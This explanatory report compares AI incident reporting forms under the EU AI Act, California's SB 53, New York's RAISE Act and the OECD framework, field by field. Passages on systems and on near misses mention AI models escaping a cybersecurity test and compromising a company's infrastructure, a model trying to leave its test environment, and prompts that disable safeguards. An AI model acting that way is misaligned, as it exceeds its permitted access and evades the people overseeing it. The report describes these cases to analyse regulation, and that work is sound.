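# AI incident reporting forms compared field by field: the EU, California, New York and the OECD

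## What these report forms are and which laws require them

An AI incident report is a company's notice to a public authority that an AI system or model has caused harm or behaved dangerously. Aviation and medicines regulators have collected similar reports for decades, but the legal duties for AI are recent. The European Union adopted its rules in 2024, California followed in 2025, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards for its mostly wealthy members, has added a voluntary framework of 29 reporting criteria. These texts weren't designed as a set, so a company with customers on both sides of the Atlantic may have to file several reports about one event, each with different contents and to a different office.

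### What the reports are for

The most obvious purpose of incident reporting is early warning. An employer whose CV-sorting software rejects a strong candidate sees one odd decision, and the software's maker may hear of three or four. Only an authority that receives reports from several makers can notice that their products fail in the same way. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning first, ahead of accountability, timely correction by the authorities and public trust. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) present prompt reporting as a way for the government to respond if threatening capabilities emerge in the most advanced models. California's approach is closer to emergency management, with reports going to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, than to the product safety approach the EU takes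 to high-risk systems, in which an authority finds the faulty product and has it fixed.

Reporting holds a company accountable by putting the facts on record under its own name, but this also gives the company a reason to write as little as possible. Regulators have tried to make candour less risky. On the EU form for the most capable models, the Commission makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, points out. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Both measures probably make reports franker, but California's exemption also means that other developers cannot simply read what went wrong at a competitor.

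That matters for the third purpose, learning across companies. The OECD's *AI Incidents* overview argues for consistent and interoperable reporting so that operators and policymakers can learn from incidents anywhere in the world. The OECD's own AI Incidents Monitor has to start from press coverage because many incidents never become public, and the OECD expects the published ones to be a small subset. Mandatory reports could fill much of that gap. Where those reports are confidential, however, other companies can learn from them only through what the authority passes on. In New York, the responsible office must report to the governor and legislature from January 2028 on, using anonymised and aggregated incident information. It can aggregate only the information that individual reports recorded in comparable form.

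### Fields, triggers and deadlines

A field, or data element, is one item of information that a report asks for, such as the date of the incident. Suppose an authority holds 200 reports and wants to know how many of the incidents affected children. If the form has a field for this, somebody can count the answers quickly. If it has only a box for a free description, some companies will mention children and others will not, and nobody can tell whether an omission means that no children were affected or that the writer did not think to mention them. Language models can now extract facts from free text with little effort, so untidy formats are less of an obstacle than they were a few years ago, but the models cannot recover a fact that the company never wrote down.

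In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU, according to press coverage summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A regulator can get these basic facts from incident reports if every company files them and fills in the same fields in the same way.

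A longer form is not always better, because in the first days after an incident a company often does not know the cause or the number of people harmed, and may guess to fill in the fields. The form's designers therefore have to decide which of the questions they may have later are worth the effort of asking every company now.

Two more terms recur throughout this report. A **trigger** is the definition of an event that someone must report. Suppose a driver scrapes a parked car. The insurer requires a report of any damage, while the police require one only if the damage exceeds €1,000, so their triggers differ. The **starting point of the deadline** is the moment from which the time to report runs. The insurer allows seven days from when the driver notices the damage, and the police allow seven days from the collision. The starting point can matter more than the number of days. A driver who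 first notices the damage ten days after the collision still has seven days to report it to the insurer but has already missed the police deadline.

An insurer's accident form and a police accident form both have a field for the place of the accident, but the insurer wants a street address and the police want only the municipality. A **crosswalk** is a table that records, for each field on one form, which field on the other form corresponds to it and how closely. Here it would show that a clerk can get the municipality from the street address but not the reverse. It would also show that the insurer's field for the policy number has no corresponding field on the police form. AI incident forms are hard to compare for the same reasons, and their contents are less familiar.

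The EU's legal term for a reportable event is "serious incident", while California and New York use "critical safety incident". The OECD distinguishes an incident, in which harm has occurred, from an "AI hazard", which could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet.

### The five instruments

Two of the five forms come under the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents. A provider is the company that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. The Commission published a draft form for these reports, with draft guidance, for public consultation in September 2025, and the form is still a draft. Article 73 kept its start date of 2 August 2026, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),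 a package of amendments, postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Until those rules apply, the reporting duty doesn't cover any systems.

Article 55 of the same Act sets a separate reporting duty for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The duty began on 2 August 2025. On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, which providers can use to show compliance with the article, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission's powers to enforce the duty began a year after the duty did, and the trade publication ComplexDiscovery noted in July 2026 that the postponement for high-risk systems had not changed that date.

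The American requirements come from state laws. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when the governor signed an amendment that aligned several key definitions with California's. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) still counts it as a separate state standard, partly because its reporting deadline is much shorter. The OECD's criteria are not binding, but the European Commission aims to align its draft guidance with the OECD framework wherever possible.

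| Instrument | Who reports | About what kind of AI | To whom | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU form for high-risk AI systems (AI Act, Article 73) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Systems in listed uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, and in certain regulated products | National market surveillance authority; the Commission's AI Office for some systems | Yes | Draft form. Not yet applicable in practice: high-risk classification starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
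| EU form for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (AI Act, Article 55) | Providers of such models | The most capable general-purpose models | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The duty is; the template is a means of meeting it | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Frontier developers | Models above a set amount of training compute | Office of Emergency Services | Yes | In force since 1 January 2026 |
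| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Models above the same amount of training compute | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes | Enacted, not yet applicable; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody has to; governments and organisations may adopt it | Any AI system | No fixed recipient | No | Published, voluntary |

### How large a model or company must be

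Three of the five instruments define their scope by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a rough measure of capability, and it appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model.

The European Union's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold of 10^25 operations has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk category. A provider may argue that its model does not belong there, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. Shortly before the rules took effect, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as makers of such models. The list has probably grown since. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*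 (2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of further models were on course to pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023. The Commission has the power to change it but had not committed to doing so.

California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at more than 10^26 operations. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can pass the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. Its law also covers a company that has only begun training a model intended to reach that size. A developer that meets these criteria is a "frontier developer", and a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million a year is a "large frontier developer". California includes affiliates' revenue in that figure.

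In both California and New York, every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue. Large frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold, have heavier obligations, such as publishing a safety framework and sending the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The threshold may also affect enforcement. In Wiley Rein's account of the New York law, civil penalties apply to failures by a large frontier developer, including failure to report an incident. A small company with a very large model would then have to report incidents but face little risk of a civil penalty if it didn't.

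A company with $200 million in revenue might train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sell access to it in Europe and the United States. It would have to report serious incidents in the EU, where the presumption applies, but would have no duty to report in California or New York, although California encourages voluntary reports about models below the threshold. If its next model took 2 × 10^26 operations, the company would become a frontier developer in both states, though not a large one. It would then have to report in California, and in New York once that state's law takes effect. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law.

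The EU's high-risk rules apply according to what a system is used for, with no compute or revenue threshold. A two-person firm that sells a simple statistical model for screening job applicants can fall under them.

### Systems and models

Most of the differences between the forms come from this contrast. A model is the trained component, and a system is what somebody builds around one or more models and puts to use. The EU's high-risk rules regulate systems by purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. A program that ranks job applicants for an employer is high-risk, while a nearly identical program that ranks documents for an archive may not be.

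The EU's rules for general-purpose models and the California and New York laws apply to the model, largely regardless of how customers use it. The OECD framework covers AI systems, as Article 73 of the EU AI Act does, but it isn't limited to a list of uses.

Suppose a small company builds a recruitment tool on a large developer's language model, and the tool rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity. The Commission's draft guidance uses a recruitment system of this kind as an example of a reportable infringement of fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the small company is the provider and must report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. It has no corresponding duty in California or New York, because it has never trained a frontier model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped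 from an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident like that falls under the AI Act's rules on models instead, because the Act does not list a developer's internal hacking test as a high-risk use.

The two kinds of company also know different things, so each can report well on only part of an incident. The maker of the recruitment tool knows which employers bought it and can find out which applicants it rejected, but may not know why the underlying model behaved as it did. The model's developer can examine the training and internal safeguards, but may never learn who lost a job offer. EU law tries to narrow this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its obligations.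 That rule, too, applies only once the postponed high-risk provisions do.

Sometimes a company sells a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, built on its own general-purpose model. Under the Omnibus, the company's high-risk report then goes to the AI Office instead of a national authority, and the AI Office passes the information on to the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. For the remaining systems, the AI Office will receive reports about the model and reports about the product built on it, on two different forms.

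## The EU form for high-risk AI systems

The form for high-risk systems is still a draft, and no company has to use it yet. The European Commission published version 1.0.0, titled *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act*, on 26 September 2025 with the draft guidance on Article 73. Companies that want to prepare have little else to work from. The Commission can still change the form, so it is worth checking where it does not fit the law.

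### Current status

The European Union had given the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue the guidance, so even the draft was eight weeks late. The Commission's consultation notice, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), set 7 November 2025 as the closing date for comments. At the time, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). That date has passed, and the Commission does not appear to have finalised either document. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft.

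Parts of the guidance are unfinished. It has bracketed dots in place of an example for medical devices, and a sentence on when providers must contact the bodies that certify products breaks off in the middle. According to the Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce's *Publication of draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, the Commission asked in the consultation for practical examples of reportable incidents and for points that the guidance should clarify.

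Article 73 already applies, but it binds nobody until the postponed rules on high-risk classification take effect. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* confirms. Article 73 is in a different chapter. Latvijas Banka simplifies this by telling companies that the reporting duty itself starts on the postponed dates, which are December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as lifts and toys.

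Many systems will stay outside the duty even after those dates. Under the transitional rule that the European Parliament and Council rewrote in the Omnibus, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A recruitment tool that first went on sale in November 2027 could reject applicants for discriminatory reasons in 2029 without its maker having to report anything, as long as its design had not changed significantly. Software usually changes within two years, so the reach of the exemption will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining or a routine update as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

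The Omnibus has also made parts of the draft guidance out of date. In 2025 the European Commission listed machinery, lifts and toys among the products whose makers would report under Article 73. The European Parliament and Council have since moved machinery to the part of Annex I for products largely exempt from the Act, which already included cars and aircraft. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028, including ones that reflect Article 73.

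### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" in the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU law obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights"
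- serious harm to property or to the environment

Much of the draft guidance interprets these few lines. The Act does not define "incident", and the European Commission gives broad examples of incidents and malfunctions, including misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. Almost any fault can qualify, so in practice whether a company has to report depends on the harm.

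The Commission proposes interpreting "directly or indirectly" with a test familiar from liability law. A fault is a cause if the harm, in the form it took, would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. A fault can also cause harm through a human decision. If a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on that reading and chooses the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly harmed the patient. Including indirect harm matters for high-risk systems because many of them only advise a person who makes the final decision.

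The Commission would narrow the test to only those cases in which people used the system as intended or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. This leaves providers some room to avoid reporting, because they can often argue that the doctor or the recruiter should have caught the mistake. The template also has no separate field for how the customer was using the system.

The European Commission's guidance on "serious" differs with the kind of harm. For health, the Commission borrows from guidance on medical devices and includes life-threatening illness, hospitalisation, lasting or temporary physical impairment, and psychological illness that keeps a person from significant everyday activities. For property, it lists economic impact first but says that the amount of damage is not decisive. The main test is whether the owner can still use the property for its purpose, although the damage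 should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. A delivery robot that cost €20,000 would need more than €1,000 of damage, and that alone would not be enough. Cultural significance and the effect on people's livelihoods also count. For environmental harm, the Commission refers to existing EU directives, under which the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage are relevant.

A disruption of critical infrastructure is reportable only if it is both serious and irreversible, and the second condition is hard to meet. The Commission's indications of irreversibility include the need to rebuild physical infrastructure, the loss of records that nobody can reliably reconstruct, and the permanent loss of a power substation or rail junction that would take years to replace. If an AI system blacked out a region for two days and engineers then restored the supply with all equipment intact,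 the disruption would be serious but probably not irreversible. The provider would then have to report it only if it also caused one of the other harms, such as a death.

The European Commission's reading of the rights provision is the most contestable part of the guidance. In the Act, the word "serious" qualifies the harm to health, property, the environment and infrastructure, but not the infringement of rights. The Commission argues that the provision is still part of the definition of a serious incident, and that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. It concludes that providers should report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". Its examples are discriminatory recruitment systems, a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric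 system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

Filtering out trivial reports is reasonable, but "large scale" is a stricter condition than "serious". If a facial recognition system wrongly matches someone to a crime and that person spends a month in jail, the infringement is serious but affects only one person. The guidance isn't fully consistent on this, since one of its examples of indirect harm is a single person who is refused a loan after a credit scoring system wrongly flags them as unreliable. The Commission also gives no number for "large scale", and a provider may not know the scale when the first complaint arrives, because each customer sees only its own cases.

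### Deadlines and the deployer's part

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit falls to 10 days if a person has died, and to 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement".

An act or omission that breaches EU law is a widespread infringement if it harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it took place or where the company responsible is based. It also qualifies if the same operator harms people's collective interests through the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. The European Commission adds in its guidance that the infringement must be a serious incident. A recruitment tool that screens out women in France, Spain and Poland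 at the same time would probably meet both conditions, which would give its provider 2 days to report it instead of the 15 days it would have if the tool did this only in its home country.

A provider has more time to report a death than to report discrimination in three countries. This is probably because infrastructure failures and cross-border infringements may still be spreading when the provider learns of them, so a fast warning can prevent more harm.

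Article 73(5) allows an incomplete initial report because two days is too short for most investigations. In its guidance, the European Commission says a provider should send an initial report even if it can't yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible. Neither the Act nor the guidance sets a deadline for the final report.

The deployer often notices an incident first, as when an employer sees that its shortlists contain no women. The Act requires the deployer to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission reads "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties, and the Commission would treat the provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. An employer could therefore have to report on software without knowing how it works, because its supplier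 has gone bankrupt or doesn't answer email at the weekend.

Under Article 73(8) of the EU AI Act, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification. It must also immediately inform the Commission of every serious incident and pass reports about fundamental rights to the national bodies that enforce those rights.

### Incidents that other EU laws already cover

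Article 73(9) is meant to spare companies from reporting the same event twice. If the provider of an Annex III system has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, it files an AI Act report only for infringements of fundamental rights. Article 73(10) sets the same limit for medical devices. Suppose an AI system for detecting skin cancer misses tumours mainly in patients with dark skin. The provider would report the harm to health under the medical device rules and the discrimination under the AI Act, possibly to a different authority.

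The European Commission identifies three other laws with equivalent reporting duties. The NIS2 Directive, on cybersecurity in important sectors, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) requires operators of essential services to report disruptions within 24 hours. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to report major computer incidents on standard templates with a data glossary. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, financial companies need to file an additional report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights.

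The Commission gives examples of incidents that would still be reported on the AI Act form. In one, a system that decides where to cut electricity during shortages repeatedly cuts off poor areas because it uses a proxy for household income. In another, an insurance tool infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises the premiums of people with hereditary conditions.

The draft guidance seems to apply this exception more widely than the AI Act does. Under Article 73(9), the exception depends on whether the *provider* is subject to the other law. The European Commission looks at the sector instead, reasoning that electricity, water and road traffic fall under NIS2 and the CER directive, so AI systems in those sectors need AI Act reports only for violations of rights. But a grid operator that has to report under NIS2 may have bought its software from a provider that doesn't.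 If that software caused a serious and irreversible disruption, the Act would require the provider to report it within two days. Under the Commission's reading, the provider would not have to report the disruption, and the AI authority would depend on whatever the cybersecurity authority passed on.

The Commission's reading also conflicts with an earlier passage of the same guidance, where the Commission explains that a disruption reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and it is irreversible. That passage would have little use if makers of infrastructure AI reported only violations of rights. The final guidance will have to settle the question, because the answer determines whether authorities will receive reports of the infrastructure failures that the Act names.

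The Commission has also promised to explain later how Article 73 fits with the reporting of personal data breaches, with product laws such as those for lifts and toys, and with the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, that act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in products with digital elements, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A company may therefore have to report an attack on its recruitment software under that act more than a year before any report could be due under Article 73.

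### The form, field by field

The template has five numbered sections.

| Part of the form | Fields |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Authority | Name of the market surveillance authority; its reference number for the incident |
| 1.2 Dates, type and classification | Date of submission; start and end of the incident; date and time of detection; date on which the "manufacturer" knew the incident was reportable; type of report; expected date of the next report; eight boxes for the kind of harm |
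| 1.3 Submitter | Role of the submitter; contact details of the provider, its authorised representative and any other submitter; authorities already informed, and under which law |
| 2.1 Category of system | Registration number in the EU database |
| 2.2 Description of system | Name; description and intended purpose; model; catalogue, serial and lot or batch numbers; software and firmware versions |
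| 3.1 Nature of incident | One free-text account of what went wrong, the effects and the likely causality |
| 3.2 AI system information | Estimated number of users affected; who was operating the system; remedial actions |
| 3.3 Initial reporter | Contact details |
| 4.1 Preliminary comments | First results of the provider's investigation; first corrective or preventive actions; further investigations planned |
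| 4.2 Cause and conclusion | Root causes; or reasons why the incident was not reportable after all; whether the provider has reviewed the risk assessment, whether it is still adequate, and the results |
| 5 General comments | Free text |

The form has roughly 80 separate entries, 47 of which are for names, addresses, telephone numbers and similar details. Most of the information an authority would want about the incident itself has to go into the single text box in part 3.1.

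**Authority and reference number.** The form has room for one authority and one reference number. When an incident affects several countries, the provider must report to the authority in each country, and each authority will assign its own number. No field links these reports. The heading is also written for a national authority, although the European Parliament and Council have since made the AI Office the recipient for some systems. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

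**Dates.** The form usefully separates the date the provider detected the incident from the date it became aware that the incident was reportable, because the gap shows how long the provider took to recognise what had happened. The law's 15-day limit runs from awareness of the serious incident, which could mean either date. If a provider learns on 1 March that its tool has been rejecting good candidates, and works out on 12 March that nearly all of them are women, the deadline could be 16 March or 27 March. The detection field is labelled "date and time" but its format has no place for a time, even though some limits run for only two days or 24 hours.

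**Type of report.** A report can be initial, follow-up, combined initial and final, or final. A final report either confirms that the incident was reportable or concludes that it was not. The option to conclude that it was not reportable is useful because a provider can report a disruption early, when it may prove irreversible, and close the case later if engineers repair the damage. The provider does not have to argue on the first day about whether the law applied.

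**Classification.** The European Commission splits the four results in the legal definition into seven boxes by separating death from harm to health, the management of infrastructure from its operation, and property from the environment. It adds an eighth box for "all other reportable incidents", but it is hard to think what would belong there, since the definition is a closed list. The form has no box for widespread infringements. The provider of the tool that screens out women in three countries would tick the box for fundamental rights, and so would a provider whose tool did this in only one. An official sorting the reports could not tell from the boxes which provider had 2 days to report and which had 15, and the form has no list of affected countries from which to work it out.

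**Submitter and other reports.** The form has a box for deployers and space for their contact details, so an employer that cannot reach the provider can use it. The investigation fields further down suit a deployer less well because they are written for the provider. The field for reports under other laws is useful because reporting duties overlap, but it has no space for the other authority's reference number, so an official who wants to find the matching NIS2 report would have to ask.

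**The AI system.** The only entry under the heading for the system's category is the registration number. The form has no field for the Annex III use, such as hiring or credit scoring, so anyone counting recruitment incidents would have to look up each number in the database or read each description. The "model" field is next to the catalogue number and apparently means the product's model designation, not an AI model. The form also has no field for the general-purpose model on which the provider built its system.

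That last gap undermines the early warning that the Commission puts first among its aims. Suppose ten small companies sell recruitment tools based on the same language model, and an update to that model makes all ten less accurate for applicants with foreign names. Ten authorities might each receive a report about a different product from a different company. They would see the common cause only if the providers happened to mention the model in the free text. The software version might not help, because a provider that uses a model over the internet may not change its own software when the supplier changes the model.

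**Users affected.** The form has a field for the estimated number of *users* affected, but in many high-risk uses the people harmed are not users. In its guidance, the European Commission uses the word for the organisations that operate a system. If three employers used a tool that wrongly rejected 40,000 applicants, the literal answer would be three. Other providers might enter 40,000, which would make totals across reports meaningless. The Commission's "large scale" condition makes the problem worse, because an authority needs the number of people affected to judge whether a rights incident was reportable. A second field, for people affected who did not use the system, would solve most of the problem.

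**Investigation.** Section 4 follows an investigation in order, from first findings through planned work to root causes. It only partly fits Article 73(6), which requires a provider to investigate without delay and to tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission counts software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files among the changes to consider. The form has a field for actions the provider has already taken but none for alterations it plans. A provider that retrains a discriminatory model on the first day and reports it on the tenth may have broken the law even if it completed the form correctly.

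The form's questions about risk assessment also don't fully match Article 73(6), which requires an assessment of the risk from the incident. On the form, the provider instead states whether it has reviewed "the" risk assessment, which seems to mean the one it made before the incident. The provider may answer no if it gives a reason.

Above the final affirmation, the European Commission states that submitting the report does not mean concluding that the system failed or caused the incident, which should make it easier to report a suspicion early. The submitter then affirms that the information is correct to the best of its knowledge.

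### Signs of a medical device form

Several of these oddities probably arose because the template was adapted from a form for medical devices. One date field refers to the "manufacturer", although the AI Act and most of the template call the responsible company a provider. The template also includes lot, batch and firmware numbers, which suit a pacemaker but make little sense for a credit scoring service. The description of the system still contains the words "Nomenclature text", which suggest that the company should choose a term from a standard product catalogue, but the template doesn't supply one. In the guidance, the European Commission acknowledges that it drew its list of serious harms to health from a document on reporting incidents with medical devices.

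The Commission probably based the template on the Manufacturer Incident Report, which medical device makers use to notify national authorities in the EU. It does not name a source, so this inference rests on the wording alone, but the leftover "manufacturer" is hard to explain otherwise. Starting from an established form was sensible because officials know how to handle a series of initial, follow-up and final reports. The parts of the template that deal with this series are its best.

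The inherited parts of the template fit worst where AI incidents differ most from device incidents. A faulty infusion pump is a physical object with a serial number and usually harms the patient connected to it, whereas a biased recruitment tool may harm thousands of people who never used it, through a model that another company trained. Under Article 73(10), makers of AI medical devices, whom the template would suit best, will use it only to report infringements of fundamental rights.

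The Commission has until December 2027 to finalise the form, when the first providers will need it. To fill one of the form's gaps, it could reuse a list of codes for types of AI that the European Parliament and Council added to the Act in the Omnibus. Organisations applying to certify AI systems use these codes to state which types they are competent to assess. One code covers generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies such as AI agents. On the incident form, such codes would let an authority count incidents by technology without reading every description, but the form would still need a separate field to identify the underlying model.

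## The EU form for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

Unlike the high-risk form, the form for the most capable general-purpose models is already in force. If a model was on the EU market before the reporting duty began in August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission also treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run, the initial training on a large amount of data, as the same model. A company might therefore argue that the later deadline also applies to a 2026 version of an older model.

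### From one sentence of law to a form

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of these models to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities (quoted from Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*). The article does not define "relevant information" or set a deadline in days, so on its own it would leave each company to design its own report.

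Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) is an unofficial online edition of the full text. Commitment 9, in the code's safety and security chapter, lists nine items of information that signatories will report and sets deadlines for reporting them.

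The Commission's template of 4 November 2025 turns that commitment into a form. Its fields are in line with the information in Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission issued the template in PDF and Word and said it would promote consistent and transparent reporting. Providers must send the completed report through EU SEND, a platform that protects document confidentiality, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

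Only Article 55 is binding on every provider. Leaving a field blank does not by itself break the law, but it may if the missing information was relevant. Completing every field doesn't guarantee compliance either, because the Code states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The European Commission also describes the Code as a temporary tool, for use until harmonised standards exist. Unlike the Code, these technical standards give companies that follow them a legal presumption of compliance. If the standards list different incident information, the Commission will probably have to revise the template.

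### Signatories and other providers

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers incident reports. Many of the 21 probably have no model that this chapter applies to, since the Commission expects it to matter to only a few providers. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and no major Chinese developer is on the list.

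Companies that have not signed must still report serious incidents. They must show that they comply by "alternative adequate means" and tell the AI Office what measures they have taken. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares their measures with the Code's. It adds that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may reduce a fine in view of commitments they have carried out. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

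In practice, this makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Suppose thieves copy a model, and its developer, which has not signed the Code, reports the theft after twelve days. Signatories promise to report such a breach within five days. The Act has no five-day deadline, but the developer would have to explain why twelve days was not an undue delay when its competitors had all agreed to five.

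### The nine items of information

Signatories report the following under Measure 9.2 of the Code, in the text that Zacherl reproduces.

| Item | In the initial report? |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximations | Yes |
| 2. The resulting harm and the victim or affected group | Yes |
| 3. The chain of events that led to the incident, directly or indirectly | Yes |
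| 4. The model involved | Yes |
| 5. A description of the available material on the model's involvement | Yes |
| 6. What the provider has done or intends to do in response | Yes |
| 7. What the provider recommends that the authorities do | Yes |
| 8. A root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any failed or circumvented safeguards | Not required |
| 9. Patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses | Not required |

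Providers add the root cause analysis and the monitoring patterns to later reports as the information becomes available, and the final report must cover all nine items. If a provider does not yet have some of the information, it says so in the report, which is a sensible way to discourage guessing in the first days. Providers redact information where other EU law requires it, and they match the level of detail to the severity of the incident.

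**Events and causes.** Suppose a technician at a water company asks a general-purpose model how to change a pump setting, follows its instructions and damages the plant beyond repair. The initial report would describe the question, the answer and the damage as a chain of events. The exact prompt and output, and why the model's safeguards did not prevent the damage, belong in the root cause analysis, which can come weeks later. But the initial report must describe the available material, such as conversation logs, so the AI Office would know what evidence exists and could request it.

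Some developers will struggle with the root cause analysis, because a company that lets anyone download its model usually cannot see what people type into the copies they run. Open-source release does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the extra obligations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer would have to rely on whatever the victim or the user passed on, but under the Code, it only has to provide information to the best of its knowledge.

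**The model.** A name such as "Model 5" may not identify what failed. Under the Code's glossary, one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and "model" refers to whichever version is relevant. A useful entry would therefore give the version and the safeguards active at the time of the incident.

Commitment 9 has no item for the names of the products built on the model, and the high-risk form has no field for the underlying model. If one language model causes failures in ten recruitment tools, its developer will name the model and may mention the tools in the chain of events, if it knows them. An official who wanted to match the developer's report with those from the ten toolmakers would have to search the descriptions in all of them.

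**Recommendations to the authority.** In this field, the provider can recommend what the authority should do. None of the other four forms has such a field. It makes sense for advanced models, because the provider will often understand the danger before the AI Office does. For example, a provider that discovers that a certain kind of prompt disables its model's safeguards may suspect that the same prompt works on competitors' models, and it could recommend that the AI Office warn them. A provider can also recommend that the authorities do nothing. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to reply, and providers may leave the field empty if they have nothing to recommend.

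**Near misses.** The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. This is also the only form that includes data on near misses. Providers report them only as a pattern connected to a serious incident, so a provider with fifty near misses and no serious incident has nothing to report under Commitment 9. The patterns must also come from post-market monitoring, which the Code defines as starting when the provider places the model on the market. If a model tried several times to leave its test environment before release and succeeded in doing something similar afterwards, the earlier attempts would fall outside the literal wording, although they might be the most informative facts about the incident. The provider could still describe them in its root cause analysis.

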